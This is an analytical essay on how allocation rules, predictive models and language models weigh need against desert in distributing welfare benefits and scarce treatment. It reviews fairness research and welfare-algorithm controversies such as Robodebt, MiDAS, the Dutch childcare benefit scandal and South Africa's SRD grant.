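A weighted sum also assumes that the two scores share a scale, so that a point of one always offsets a fixed amount of the other. At 65/35, one point of need counts as much as about 1.9 points of contributions, whether it separates mild discomfort from slight hardship or hunger from starvation. No fact about the claimants determines this ratio. Suppose a contribution score of 100 stands for 50 years of work, so that A has worked for 10 years, B for 30, C for 45 and D for 20. If the office then decides that 40 years is a full record and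 caps the score there, A's contribution score rises to 25, B's to 75, C's to 100 and D's to 50. With the weights still at 70/30, A now totals 70.5, B 71.5, C 65 and D 71, so the grants go to B and D, and A loses hers although the office has learned nothing new about her.

Multiplying the scores would avoid this problem, since doubling everyone's contribution score would leave the ranking unchanged. But a claimant with no contributions would score zero, however great her need.

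The floor doesn't require an exchange rate between need and contributions. Need determines who is eligible and contributions determine who comes first, so any change of scale that keeps the claimants in the same order gives the same result. Using the floor does assume that the line at 60 marks a real difference. Above that line, differences in need have no effect, so A's 90 counts for no more than B's 70. If the office moves the floor to 75, the grants go to A and D. If the office moves it to 50, they go to B and C. A floor makes most sense when the threshold corresponds to something outside the formula, such as being unable to buy enough food.

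Reserving one grant for each principle also requires only a ranking of the claimants. It suits an office whose members cannot agree on how much desert should count against need but can agree to alternate between them. Its weakness is that B does fairly well on both principles but gets nothing because she comes first on neither. The office must still decide how many grants to reserve for each principle, which is itself a way of weighting them, and what to do if the same person comes first on both.

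### What a few axioms rule out

Economists have tried to narrow the choice by stating general conditions and proving which rules satisfy them. Martínez and Moreno-Ternero (2025), in *Proportional redistribution*, describe each member of a society by two numbers, income and need, and ask how to divide the total income. They require that a rule treat people with the same income and need alike, respond smoothly to small changes, and give the same result in any currency. They add three further conditions:

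- No group can gain by shifting incomes and needs among its own members.
- Applying the rule a second time changes nothing.
- A person with no income and no need gets nothing.

Only two rules satisfy all of these conditions. One leaves everyone with their own income, and the other divides the total income in proportion to need. Any compromise between the two violates at least one of the conditions.

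For example, suppose Ana earns 80 and needs 30, while Ben earns 20 and needs 70. A rule that averages income and need gives Ana 55 and Ben 45. Applying it again to those new incomes gives Ana 42.5 and Ben 57.5. Each round moves them closer to 30 and 70, the allocation based on need alone. Without the condition about applying the rule twice, Martínez and Moreno-Ternero show that weighted mixtures of income and need become possible again, with a weight that may depend on how total income compares with total need.

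Dropping the condition seems reasonable for pensions. It treats the result of the first round as a person's new income, but paying Dana a pension does not change what she earned at 40, so her contribution record stays the same each time the office runs the formula. The condition is more persuasive for a tax based only on what people have now.

Social Security also violates the condition about groups. If Dana and Luis could average their earnings records, each would have $5,000 a month in earnings and a pension of $2,345.80, and together they would gain $42.60 a month. They would gain because the formula replaces a larger share of low earnings. Workers cannot exploit this because they cannot trade their records, so a legislature that wants to help low earners has little reason to give up the formula over it.

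## Value choices made by predictive models and language models

The weights in pension laws and transplant policies are public, so anyone who objects to how two people's benefits compare can see which number to dispute. A predictive model's weights describe only how facts about people relate to some outcome. The people who choose that outcome and decide how to use the prediction supply the view about who should get what.

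### Prediction and decision

*Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (Kuppler, Kern and colleagues, 2021) divides automated allocation into two tasks. In the prediction task, a model estimates something the agency cannot yet observe, such as whether a jobseeker will still be out of work in six months. In the decision task, a rule uses those estimates to determine who gets a training place. *From fair predictions to just decisions?* (2022), by the same group, adds that an agency needs the prediction only if it cannot observe the relevant fact. For example, a pension office that distributes benefits by contributions paid can look up those contributions.

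The later paper describes a hypothetical university department with a model that predicts each researcher's h-index, a measure based on how much a person has published and how often others cite that work. When the department fills new posts, it interviews the 10% of applicants with the highest predictions, because it thinks they deserve the interviews most. Some philosophers would deny that work a researcher has not yet done can make her deserving. When the department offers career support to existing staff, it picks the 10% with the lowest predictions, because they need it most. It can use the same model for both purposes by reversing the ranking.

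In another example from the paper, an institution has two identical goods to give to three people, A, B and C. The paper's inequality figures fit starting levels of 2 for A, 4 for B and 1 for C, on some scale of how well each person is doing. Receiving one good would raise A's level by 2, B's by 3 and C's by 4.

| Goods go to | A ends with | B ends with | C ends with | Total | Inequality (Gini) |
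|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4 | 7 | 1 | 12 | 0.33 |
| A and C | 4 | 4 | 5 | 13 | 0.05 |
| B and C | 2 | 7 | 5 | 14 | 0.24 |

A rule that puts the worst-off first helps C and A, as does one that makes outcomes as equal as possible. An efficiency rule, which maximizes total gain, helps C and B, although B was best off to begin with. A lottery gives everyone a two-in-three chance of being helped. The institution cannot use desert to choose between them, because the table doesn't include anything they have done. Even if a perfectly accurate model supplied every number in the table, the institution would still have to choose a row.

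### What the model predicts

The choice of target variable can settle much of the question of who should benefit before anyone discusses it. Suppose a city has one vacant flat and three homeless applicants. Its analysts estimate each applicant's risk of death or a hospital stay over the next year, with and without the flat.

| Applicant | Risk without housing | Risk with housing | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
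| Rosa | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| Tariq | 60% | 35% | 25 points |
| Paul | 40% | 5% | 35 points |

If the city ranks people by predicted harm without housing, Rosa comes first, then Tariq, then Paul. Ranking them by predicted gain from housing reverses the order, since Rosa may be so ill that a flat alone does little to protect her. The same conflict arose between Anna's spinal injury and Ben's schizophrenia, where one patient was worse off and the other could benefit more. A hospital committee that weighs severity against benefit knows it is doing so, but a city that buys a "risk model" has chosen severity, perhaps without noticing the alternative.

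Convenience may also influence whether a model predicts harm or the gain from housing. Nobody can observe the same person both housed and unhoused, so estimating the gain requires a randomised trial or strong assumptions. Predicting harm looks easier because the city already has records of who died or went to hospital. But those records can mislead, because caseworkers may have found housing for the people they worried about most. If the housing worked, those people will appear in the data as low risk, and a model that doesn't account for this will rate similar applicants as safe.

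A prediction target can also fail to match the principle the agency meant to follow. *From fair predictions to just decisions?* describes a hospital that wants to allocate treatment by medical need and uses past spending on treatment to measure it. Poor patients spend less than wealthy patients who are equally ill, so the hospital will underestimate their need even if its model predicts spending perfectly. Measures of desert can fail similarly. A probation panel might count re-arrests to judge how often someone has reoffended, but American police are more likely to arrest Black people than white people who offend at the same rate.

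### What fairness measures leave out

Computer scientists have proposed many statistical tests of fairness, most of which compare groups such as men and women. Demographic parity requires a model to make a positive prediction for the same share of each group. Other tests compare errors. For example, a model that predicts who will stay unemployed has equal true positive rates if it identifies the same share of the women who will stay unemployed as of the men who will.

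Kuppler and colleagues imagine a labour market in which discrimination makes women more likely than men to stay unemployed. Suppose 100 women and 100 men register with an agency that has 100 training places, and 60 of the women and 40 of the men will still be out of work after six months. If the agency distributes places by need and predicts perfectly, they go to those 60 women and 40 men. Demographic parity would require 50 of each, so ten women who will stay unemployed would lose their places to ten men who would have found work anyway.

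The researchers link demographic parity to luck egalitarianism, because it treats a person's sex as a matter of luck that should not affect the result. They think it can be useful when an agency distributes by desert and wants to keep luck out of its judgements. When the agency distributes by need, demographic parity hides differences in need between the sexes that should affect the result.

Tests that compare errors avoid this problem, but they do not test for need either, because they examine only the predictions. A model that predicted every jobseeker's future correctly would pass all of them, whether the agency then trained the people who will stay unemployed or the people who will soon find work.

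Comparing what groups actually receive can overlook both desert and need. In *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi imagine a bank clerk who tosses a coin for every loan. Every group has the same chance of getting a loan, but who gets one has nothing to do with who deserves it. They also imagine a society in which only 1% of people have enough, and that share is roughly the same in every group. Comparing the groups would reveal no problem, although nearly everyone's needs go unmet.

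Group comparisons still matter because an overall figure can hide a serious injustice, as when 95% of people have enough and the other 5% all belong to one group. Hertweck and colleagues therefore want designers to choose a principle, measure how far individuals fall short of it, and check whether those shortfalls affect some groups more than others. For a benefit based on need, an agency could start by measuring the share of people below the minimum who receive nothing. *From fair predictions to just decisions?* proposes checking for prediction errors in groups beyond those that discrimination law protects. A public agency is often the only source of a benefit, so if its model were consistently wrong about left-handed people, they would have nowhere else to apply.

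### Ranking when most people go without

Moon and Guha (2026), researchers at the University of Toronto, argue in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* that ranking itself can widen the gaps between groups. They compare strict ranking, which serves everyone in the top category before anyone in the next, with a weighted rule, which gives each category a fixed share of whatever is available.

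Researchers compared a strict ranking with a weighted rule, using shelter figures from a large North American city. Both rules favored families over single adults. If 5% of the shelter population could get permanent housing, strict ranking would house 5.5% of refugees and 4.4% of other people. Refugees' chances would be 26% higher because more of them are in families. Under the weighted rule, which would reserve 70% of the homes for families and 30% for single adults, the gap would fall to 13%. It would do this by giving single adults some homes that would otherwise go to families, which is a real drawback if families need them more.

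The gap under strict ranking is only 1.1 percentage points, so a city official might consider it trivial. Measuring a gap as a difference or as a ratio can give very different results when resources are scarce. If one group has a 40% chance and another has a 1% chance, and both rise by one point, the difference stays at 39 points but the ratio falls from 40 to about 20. Moon and Guha think ratios better reflect how applicants experience a system.

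Moon, Tamura and Guha (2026), in *The Accuracy Trap*, extend the argument to risk scores. In their model, average risk is higher in group A than in group B by an amount Δ. The score Y mixes a person's true risk Z with random noise ε:

Y = ρZ + √(1 − ρ²) ε

Here ρ measures accuracy, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a perfect ranking. Everyone who scores above a cutoff t gets the resource. When the cutoff is high, the ratio of group A's selection rate to group B's grows roughly in proportion to exp(tρΔ). This is because a bell curve falls so steeply at its edge that a small difference in averages makes a large proportional difference there. Scarcity raises t and better prediction raises ρ, and because the formula multiplies them, each strengthens the other's effect.

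The researchers checked this with a simulated population of 20,000, records of 135,482 American breast cancer patients, and 583 families known to a Toronto child welfare agency. The table gives the percentage of each group that would get help as places become scarcer.

| Share of everyone who gets help | Simulation (A, B) | Breast cancer (Black, White) | Toronto families (inner, outer city) |
|---|---|---|---|
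| 95% | 97.4, 92.6 | 96.8, 94.8 | 97.0, 93.9 |
| 25% | 32.9, 17.1 | 37.3, 23.3 | 32.6, 21.5 |
| 5% | 7.4, 2.6 | 8.8, 4.5 | 9.1, 3.2 |

Adding noise to the scores narrowed the gaps. In the simulation, if ρ fell from 1 to 0.2, about 5.5% of group A and 4.5% of group B would get a place when places were scarcest. Moon and colleagues conclude that imprecise ranking has been protecting the group with lower scores. But as help becomes scarcer, the gap widens only as a ratio. In percentage points, the simulated gap is largest, at nearly 20 points, when about half the people get help, and shrinks to less than 5 when only one person in twenty does.

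Whether the gap is unjust depends on why the scores differ. In all three cases, the group with higher predicted risk gets more help. Among the breast cancer patients, 10.7% of Black patients and 5.5% of White patients died of the disease within five years. If a hospital offered extra care to the 5% at greatest risk, it would choose Black patients about twice as often as White patients, which roughly matches the difference in their death rates. Someone who distributes by need should welcome that. Adding noise would help White patients here only by passing over people at greater risk.

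The argument is more worrying when the score measures something other than need. For the Toronto families, a language model labelled 37,201 case notes by whether they recorded progress towards the family's goals, and each family's risk score was the share of its notes without progress. A family might score highly because it is in serious trouble, because the parents refuse to cooperate, or because its caseworker writes brief notes. Trouble is a reason to send help, but an official who cares about desert might treat a refusal as a reason to withhold it. If inner-city caseworkers wrote briefer notes, a precise ranking could turn that habit into a large gap in who gets help. A hospital that ranks patients by spending would exclude the poor more thoroughly as its predictions of spending improved.

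### Lotteries and queues

Moon and colleagues suggest that agencies could place cases in broad bands and draw lots within each band. This is easiest to defend when the score cannot reliably distinguish the people in a band. If a score is often wrong by five points, someone with 71 has little claim to go ahead of someone with 70. Wider bands mean the draw will more often favour a person who clearly needs the help less than someone it passes over.

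A lottery among all applicants is the extreme case. With five flats and 100 applicants, everyone has a 5% chance. *From fair predictions to just decisions?* treats this as the closest thing to equal treatment for a good that can't be divided. No group has better odds than another, and nobody can improve their chances by learning what to tell a caseworker. But a man who may die on the street has the same chance as a man who can sleep on his brother's sofa.

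First come, first served also ignores need, and it is less neutral than it looks, because the order in which people apply depends on who hears about the benefit, who has a working phone and who can spend a morning in a queue. People in crisis are likely to apply late. But a queue has one advantage over repeated lotteries. Someone who keeps her place will eventually reach the front if flats keep becoming available, while an unlucky person could lose draws for years.

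Moon and Guha accept that lotteries and queues are arguably fairer procedures than ranking, but point out that ignoring need may be ethically or politically infeasible when some people's needs are much more acute than others'. An agency can avoid most of this problem by using need to decide who enters the draw. This resembles the floor in the example of two grants and four claimants, except that chance rather than contributions decides among those above the floor.

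### Language models and scarce treatment

In the Toronto study, a language model labelled the notes and a formula then produced the ranking. A hospital or benefits office could instead ask a language model directly who should come first. There would then be no target variable or published weights to inspect, so the main way to find out which principle the model follows would be to give it cases and record its choices.

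In August, Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 208 short cases for *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas*. Each case ended with a choice between two medically defensible actions, and the model had to answer with a single letter. The researchers had labelled each action as promoting the patient's autonomy, the patient's welfare, avoiding harm, or justice. When one of the two actions promoted justice, the models chose it between 57% of the time (Qwen3-14B) and 70% (DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-OSS-20B). Every model chose justice more often than any other value.

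Zhao and colleagues divided justice into need, equity (correcting for barriers such as distance or language), equality and overall benefit. Most of the models' choices in favour of justice came under equality, and fewer under need or equity. The researchers conclude that the models favour equal distribution over need and respond too little to how ill patients are.

That conclusion depends on the study's definition of equality, which concerns whether a very expensive therapy, costing perhaps $2 million a year, is justifiable when it takes up a disproportionate share of a limited budget. Someone might refuse the therapy to keep shares equal, but also to treat sicker patients or to help more people overall. The head-to-head results also compare justice with autonomy or the patient's welfare, not equal shares with greater need. The study is good evidence that these models often put a shared budget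 ahead of an individual patient's interests, but weaker evidence that they prefer equality to need.

For three GPT models, the odds of choosing the action that respected autonomy were also 5.7 times as high when the decision-maker in the case was an individual as when it was a committee. Zhao and colleagues call this an authority bias, but they did not test the same case with different decision-makers. Cases about justice mostly involved committees, so the models may have been responding to differences between the dilemmas rather than to who was deciding. GPT-4.1, one of the models they tested, wrote the cases, and no doctors or patients answered them for comparison.

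### Do models share people's sense of fairness?

*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, September 2026) used answers from 150 people, mostly in the United States and Canada. Each participant had considered ten divisions of a treasure among four pirates, from one pirate's point of view. Some said whether their share was acceptable, and others said whether they would swap it for another pirate's. The researchers then asked language models the same questions.

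The seven main models' rate of agreement with the matching participant ranged from 55% (DeepSeek-R1) to 67% (Phi-4-14B). More advanced models did no better, and GPT-5.6-Terra, the most recent, agreed 61% of the time. These figures understate the models' performance because people also disagree with one another. If 60% of people accept a share, a model that always accepts it can agree with only 60% of them. The models' agreement with the most common human answer to each question ranged from 60% to 82%.

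The models were generally less likely than people to find an allocation acceptable. In one comparison, participants knew only their own share, which met at least a relaxed standard of fairness. People found it acceptable 80% of the time and GPT-5.6-Terra 33% of the time. The models also behaved more like textbook economic agents. They accepted more than 80% of the swaps that would benefit both pirates, while people accepted fewer than half, and most models never made a swap that helped another pirate at their own expense, though a substantial fraction of people did.

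Han and colleagues then tried training the models further on the human answers, a method called fine-tuning. Phi-4-14B improved on questions about whether a share was acceptable, but mainly by giving the most common human answer instead of distinguishing fair shares from unfair ones. Gemma-3-27B's accuracy on the swap questions fell by over 40%. The researchers think the dataset was too small, so a larger one might work better.

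Suppose an agency trains a model on public opinion, and 60% of people would give a heavy smoker less firewood. If the model learns the most common answer, it will give the smoker less every time, and the views of the other 40% will have no effect on any decision.

The pirate experiment did not test need or merit, because no pirate was hungrier than the others or had done more to find the treasure. The models were also judging their own shares, whereas a benefits office would ask them to decide between other people.

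Other researchers have used models as third-party allocators. In studies that Han and colleagues review, models were at least as good as people at finding divisions in which nobody prefers another person's share, and they gave more weight than people did to the total value of the result. Research on moral dilemmas, including the 2025 kidney allocation study *Who gets the kidney?*, found that models rarely express indecision. This is a weakness in cases like Anna's and Ben's, where there may be no fact about whose need is greater and a doctor might hesitate or suggest drawing lots.

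These experiments reveal little about how a model would treat two welfare claimants who differ in both need and contributions. Researchers could start with the firewood cases, asking a model many times to divide the logs between Wolf and Koch, with and without the smoking, and comparing the spread of its answers with the spread among the German participants.

### Developers' rules for contested questions

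AI companies publish rules for how their models should handle political disagreement. OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, told models to describe the significant views fairly and not to pursue an agenda of their own. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 asks it to give balanced information on questions that divide reasonable people because of their values, and to be reticent about its own opinions on them, much as a civil servant would be. Whether contributions should count for more than need is such a question.

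These rules work well when a voter asks a chatbot whether pensions should depend on past work. They help less when a caseworker uploads ten applications and asks for the three most deserving. The model can describe both desert and need, but any list of three names implies some weighting of the two. Asking the caseworker which allocation rule applies would fit the developers' guidance better than producing a confident list.

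The wording of the request may also affect which principle the model uses. Han and colleagues examined the written reasoning of three models. When asked whether a share was acceptable, the models usually compared it with a standard of fairness, but when asked about swapping, they focused mostly on their own gain unless nobody had reason to envy anyone else. By analogy, a model might rank the same ten applicants differently if asked "Who is most deserving?" rather than "Who is most at risk?"

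Han and colleagues recommend that designers treat the wording as part of the system and have the model report the criterion it applied. This would help an applicant who wants to appeal, but the reported criterion may not be the one that determined the ranking. An agency can check by changing one fact, such as the length of an applicant's work record, and running the request again. If the order changes when the model reported ranking people only by need, the report was wrong.

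## What the welfare algorithm controversies show

An agency can run that kind of check before it relies on a model. In the best-known welfare scandals, nobody did anything similar until people had lost money or care, and courts, auditors and inquiries had to work out what had happened. None of these systems was a language model, and some used arithmetic simple enough to do by hand.

In each of these scandals, an automated system harmed people who couldn't easily fight back. But some involved a contestable view about who should get help, while in others the state got its arithmetic or its own law wrong. The systems' purposes also differed. Officials in Australia, Michigan, the Netherlands and Britain were looking for people who received too much, whereas those in Arkansas, Serbia and South Africa were trying to measure need.

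### Robodebt and the averaged fortnight

Australia's income support is based on need over short periods. Recipients report their earnings each fortnight, and the payment falls as earnings rise. Someone who earned well in October can still get help in March if she has no work by then.

In 2015 the Department of Human Services began a scheme, soon known as Robodebt, to recover supposed overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year. It compared the income people had reported with the pay their employers had declared to the tax office. If a recipient did not explain a mismatch, the computer divided the employer's figure evenly across the fortnights in the period, according to passages from the official inquiry quoted on the blog barnoldlaw (2023). If this average was too high for the benefit the recipient had received, they appeared to owe money.

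Suppose the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight, and a recipient keeps her first A$100 of earnings but loses 50 cents of benefit for every dollar after that. (The real rates were slightly different.) Mia earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the financial year. Then she loses her job, claims the benefit for the other 13 fortnights, and truthfully reports that she earns nothing. Her employer declares A$26,000 for the year, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight.

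| | Earnings per fortnight on benefit | Benefit due per fortnight | Benefit due over 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | A$0 | A$500 | A$6,500 |
| After averaging | A$1,000 | A$50 | A$650 |
| Supposed overpayment | | A$450 | A$5,850 |

Mia owes nothing, but the computer bills her for nine-tenths of the benefit she received. According to the inquiry, as quoted by Self-Employed Australia, the plan also included an automatic 10% penalty, which would add A$585 to her bill.

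Averaging does no harm if someone earns the same amount every fortnight. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor who wrote a report for the inquiry, explains in Austaxpolicy that this is unlikely for people without standard full-time hours, and especially for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. In ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, he writes that Australia has amended its social security law more than 20 times since 1980 to encourage recipients to take part-time and casual work. The method was therefore most likely to produce false debts for people who had done what the law encouraged. These people deserved better treatment than average if effort to find work is a basis for desert.

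Staff had previously used averaging only in limited circumstances, often with the recipient's agreement. Under Robodebt, it happened automatically, and recipients had to prove that they did not owe the money. LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings* explains that the law required officials to be satisfied that a person was overpaid in a particular fortnight, which a yearly average cannot show.

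Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. The government's statement, Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, puts the number of victims at more than 500,000. The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful in late 2019. In 2020 the government reduced all debts that relied on averaging to zero and the prime minister apologised, according to an overview by APRA (2024), Australia's banking and insurance regulator. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reported in 2023 that averaging, as the department used it, was neither accurate nor lawful. After a further class action settlement in June 2026, SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026)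 put the cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, well above the debts it had tried to collect.

Neither desert nor need justifies billing Mia. Even a minister who believes that claimants should repay every dollar they were not owed has no reason to bill her, because she was owed all the money she received.

### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Unemployment insurance depends mostly on desert, and Michigan's fraud penalties depend on it even more directly. Fraud means deliberately misleading the agency, so the agency has to decide whether a claimant lied or made a mistake before it imposes a penalty.

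The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, compared claimants' information with other records and treated discrepancies as fraud. Gilman (2026) reports in *Code and Consequences* that over two years it accused more than 40,000 people without human involvement. The state demanded the supposed overpayment back, plus a 400% penalty, so a claimant with a $1,000 discrepancy could owe $5,000. An audit later found that 93% of the accusations were wrong. More than a thousand of the accused declared bankruptcy.

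Gilman lists several causes, including incomplete data, inaccurate calculations, and computer-generated notices whose design led people to admit fraud by accident. Some of the calculations spread a claimant's quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks, which is Robodebt's mistake on a smaller scale. The system also did not distinguish fraud from innocent error.

Involving staff did not fix this. The journalist Robert Charette reported in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018 that Michigan reviewed fraud findings in which an employee had played some part and found that 44% of them were also wrong. An employee who looks at the same faulty figures the computer used has little chance of noticing the errors.

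In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held that people whom the agency had penalised without due process could sue the state for damages, and the state agreed to pay $20 million. MiDAS failed by the standard of desert itself because it never established who had lied, which should especially trouble anyone who thinks liars deserve a heavy penalty. Officials may also have been too eager to punish the undeserving, as some accounts of the case suggest.

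### Dutch childcare benefit and the missing €100

The Dutch childcare benefit goes to parents who work or study, and it covers a larger share of their childcare costs if their income is low. It therefore combines conditionality with need. The tax authority pays in advance and calculates the final amount later, so parents sometimes have to repay money even when nobody has done anything wrong.

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a risk model to score benefit applications, and officials checked those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reported that not having Dutch nationality raised a parent's score, and that the officials who checked the parent's file received no explanation for the score. The Dutch data protection authority found the tax authority's use of nationality data unlawful and discriminatory, and fined it €2.75 million.

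The model influenced who faced a check, but the damage came largely from the tax authority's all-or-nothing approach afterward. Parents who could not prove they had paid their full share of the childcare costs had to return the whole year's benefit. Suppose a mother's childcare costs €12,000, the benefit covers €11,000, and she can document only €11,900 in payments. A proportional repayment would be about €92. Under the all-or-nothing approach, she would owe €11,000, or 120 times as much.

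For years the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, accepted that the law required this, but it changed its position in October 2019. A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that the authorities had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law, and it criticised parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority. The government resigned the following month. Early estimates put the number of affected parents at about 26,000, but well over that number have since qualified for compensation.

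Accurate data would have protected Mia but not this mother, who really was missing proof of €100. Parliament had demanded a tougher approach after a gang registered people from Bulgaria at Dutch addresses to collect benefits, and some voters probably thought that anyone with incomplete paperwork should face the consequences. A harsh rule might deter fraud, but it is hard to think of a plausible theory of desert on which a careless parent should lose €11,000.

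### Britain's October and November statements

The UK Department for Work and Pensions has tried to distinguish choosing claims for a check from accusing claimants of fraud. In October 2026 a member of Parliament asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation each year since 2023, how many of those referrals were upheld, and how the rates differed between groups. The department replied that it does not use AI or machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and it gave none of the figures (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026).

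Four weeks later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing an AI model to identify claims for review in Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for working-age people on low incomes. The department said that staff would make all the decisions.

Both statements can be true. Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains that a review checks whether a claimant is getting too much or too little, and whether there may be fraud. A model that selects claims for review therefore does not send them directly to fraud investigators, although a reviewer might later do so. Still, anyone who read only the October answer could easily conclude that AI has no role in deciding whom the department scrutinises.

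Since 2021, the department has used a separate model to score requests for Universal Credit advances, which are loans that help people pay their bills until their first regular payment arrives. An employee then reviews the requests that seem riskiest. Before the online system, every applicant had the burden of attending a face-to-face meeting.

Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, reports that over three years staff refused about 7,000 requests that the model had flagged. These refusals, less than 0.2% of applications, saved less than £5 million, or at most about £700 each. Judging whether this was worthwhile would also require knowing how many genuine applicants waited longer for money because of a false alarm.

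The department's analysis found two disparities. The model was more likely to flag people aged 35 and over, but staff were less likely to conclude that those flags were correct. This suggests that it flagged older applicants more often than the evidence warranted. It also flagged non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, but staff refused the same proportion of flagged requests from both groups. That might mean the two groups differed in risk, or that staff tended to trust the flag. The department says it will retrain the model. It lacks the data to test fully for discrimination on legally protected characteristics other than age.

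### Home care hours in Arkansas

Arkansas's ARChoices programme pays for carers who help elderly and disabled people to wash, dress and eat, so that they don't have to move into a nursing home. The programme allocates care by need, and the state wasn't looking for fraud when it changed how it did this. Until 2016 a nurse visited each person and used her judgement to set the weekly hours. The state then introduced a formula. An assessor asked a long list of questions, and software used some of the answers to put the person into one of a fixed number of groups, each with a set allowance of hours.

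The change had a reasonable argument behind it, because two nurses might give different hours of care to people with the same disability, while a formula treats them alike. But close to half of the programme's roughly 8,000 recipients lost hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32, although her condition had not improved.

Some of the cuts were plain mistakes. In a 2018 investigation for *The Verge*, Colin Lecher reported that the software mishandled diabetes and cerebral palsy. In one case an assessor recorded that an amputee had no foot problems because the foot was missing. Legal Aid of Arkansas sued on behalf of people in the programme, and in 2018 a state judge blocked the formula. He ruled that the state had not properly notified the public before adopting it, and did not decide how many hours anyone needed.

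Correcting the mistakes would not have settled how many hours of care people should get. Researchers had built the groups by studying how much care different kinds of patients use, so the formula could show that one person typically requires more care than another, but not whether 32 hours is enough for someone who can't get out of bed alone. An official has to choose the hours for each group, and that choice depends on how much harm the state is willing to tolerate and how much it is willing to spend.

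### Funeral money on Serbia's social card

Serbia's cash assistance for poor households is also based on need. Since March 2022 the government has run a register called the social card, which combines data about claimants' income, property and households from many official databases. When a household appears to no longer qualify, the system alerts a social worker. The government presented the register as a way to distribute help more fairly.

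Amnesty International's *Trapped by Automation* (2023) described a Roma woman who lost her assistance because a charity's donation for her daughter's funeral appeared in her records as income. Scrap collectors also had trouble, since small, irregular sales could make them look better off than they were. Amnesty reported that about 22,000 fewer people were receiving assistance than before the register began. Some people will have stopped qualifying for ordinary reasons, so this figure is not a count of mistakes. The A 11 Initiative, a Serbian rights organisation, had challenged the law in the Constitutional Court, which had not ruled when Amnesty published its report.

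Software that adds the donation to the mother's income produces a correct total but an incorrect measure of her need. She could not have spent the money on food, and after the funeral she was as poor as before.

### South Africa's bank checks

South Africa made the same kind of mistake on a far larger scale. In May 2020 it introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant for adults aged 18 to 59 who cannot support themselves. The grant is now R370 a month, and an applicant's income must not exceed R624 a month. (A rule from 2022 also disqualifies people who unreasonably refuse work or education, but the dispute has been about need.)

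Twala (2025) gave the High Court's judgment on the scheme in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*. The agency's software looks for applicants in government databases, such as the tax and unemployment insurance records, and checks how much money entered their bank accounts that month. If the databases and the bank records conflict, the software uses the bank records.

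Suppose Thandi has no work. Her sister lends her R500 for food, and a neighbour without a bank account asks her to receive R200 on his behalf. The bank check shows R700, so she is refused. Twala held that income means money a person receives regularly from work or investments, and by that definition Thandi's income is zero. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) describes the same problem with temporary loans and money received for someone else.

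The databases were unreliable too. The organisations that brought the case cited a research estimate that out-of-date employment data had caused wrongful refusals for 4.5 million of the 13 million people who qualified, or about 35%. Roberts (2026), in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*, reports that in the appeal court they gave a database error rate of 33% and said that the authorities rejected 99% of applicants' appeals. That rejection rate does not show that nearly all the original decisions were right, because the rules did not allow applicants to submit new evidence. Thandi, for example, could not have shown that the R500 was a loan. The government conceded in court that this process was too narrow.

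In April 2022 the government lowered the income limit from R595 to R350 and made applications online-only. Approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million in a month. After another lawsuit, the government raised the limit to R624. It estimated that 18.3 million people had incomes below that limit, but Twala found that it had budgeted for only 10.5 million.

Twala accepted that a scheme of this size needs safeguards against fraud, and he allowed the application form to ask people how they support themselves. But he found the online-only rule and both automated checks unlawful, and concluded that the government used them to keep eligible people out and save money. The court ordered the government to accept applications in person, raise the grant progressively and increase the income limit in line with the cost of living.

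The government appealed. Damons (2026) reported in *South Africa* that, at the hearing on 25 August 2026, the Treasury warned that expanding the grant could cost up to R139 billion a year, and judges questioned whether online applications unfairly exclude people without phones or internet access. As of 25 November, the Supreme Court of Appeal had still not ruled, Damons (2026) reported in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*. About 8 million people were receiving the grant, and the government had put its plan for a permanent replacement on hold until the judgment.

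If there was money for only 10.5 million grants, any method would have left out some people in need. The government could have helped the poorest first and defended that choice in public. Instead, those who missed out included people with old entries in a database and people who had borrowed money to eat. No theory of need would justify leaving them out on those grounds. A lottery would have been fairer, because it would not have counted a loan from a relative against anyone.

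### Does fraud detection bring in desert?

Some critics see a common pattern in these cases, in which a legislature creates a programme for people in need and the agency running it then adds a test of whether they are honest, respectable or worthy. On this view, fraud detection makes desert a criterion for benefits without a vote by the legislature.

Gilman's history of American welfare gives the view some support. Long before agencies had algorithms, caseworkers searched recipients' homes, tested them for drugs and took their fingerprints. She argues that automated systems continue this "fraud-first presumption" and that a model that puts support first should replace them. Politicians have encouraged such suspicion in Australia too. According to the extract in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the Royal Commission heard evidence that welfare fraud there was tiny, but observed that the public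 would not have learned this from ministers.

How checks fall on different groups is more direct evidence. The Dutch model gave parents a higher score for lacking Dutch nationality, and the British model flagged people over 35 too often. These people faced extra suspicion because of a trait they shared with others, regardless of what they had done.

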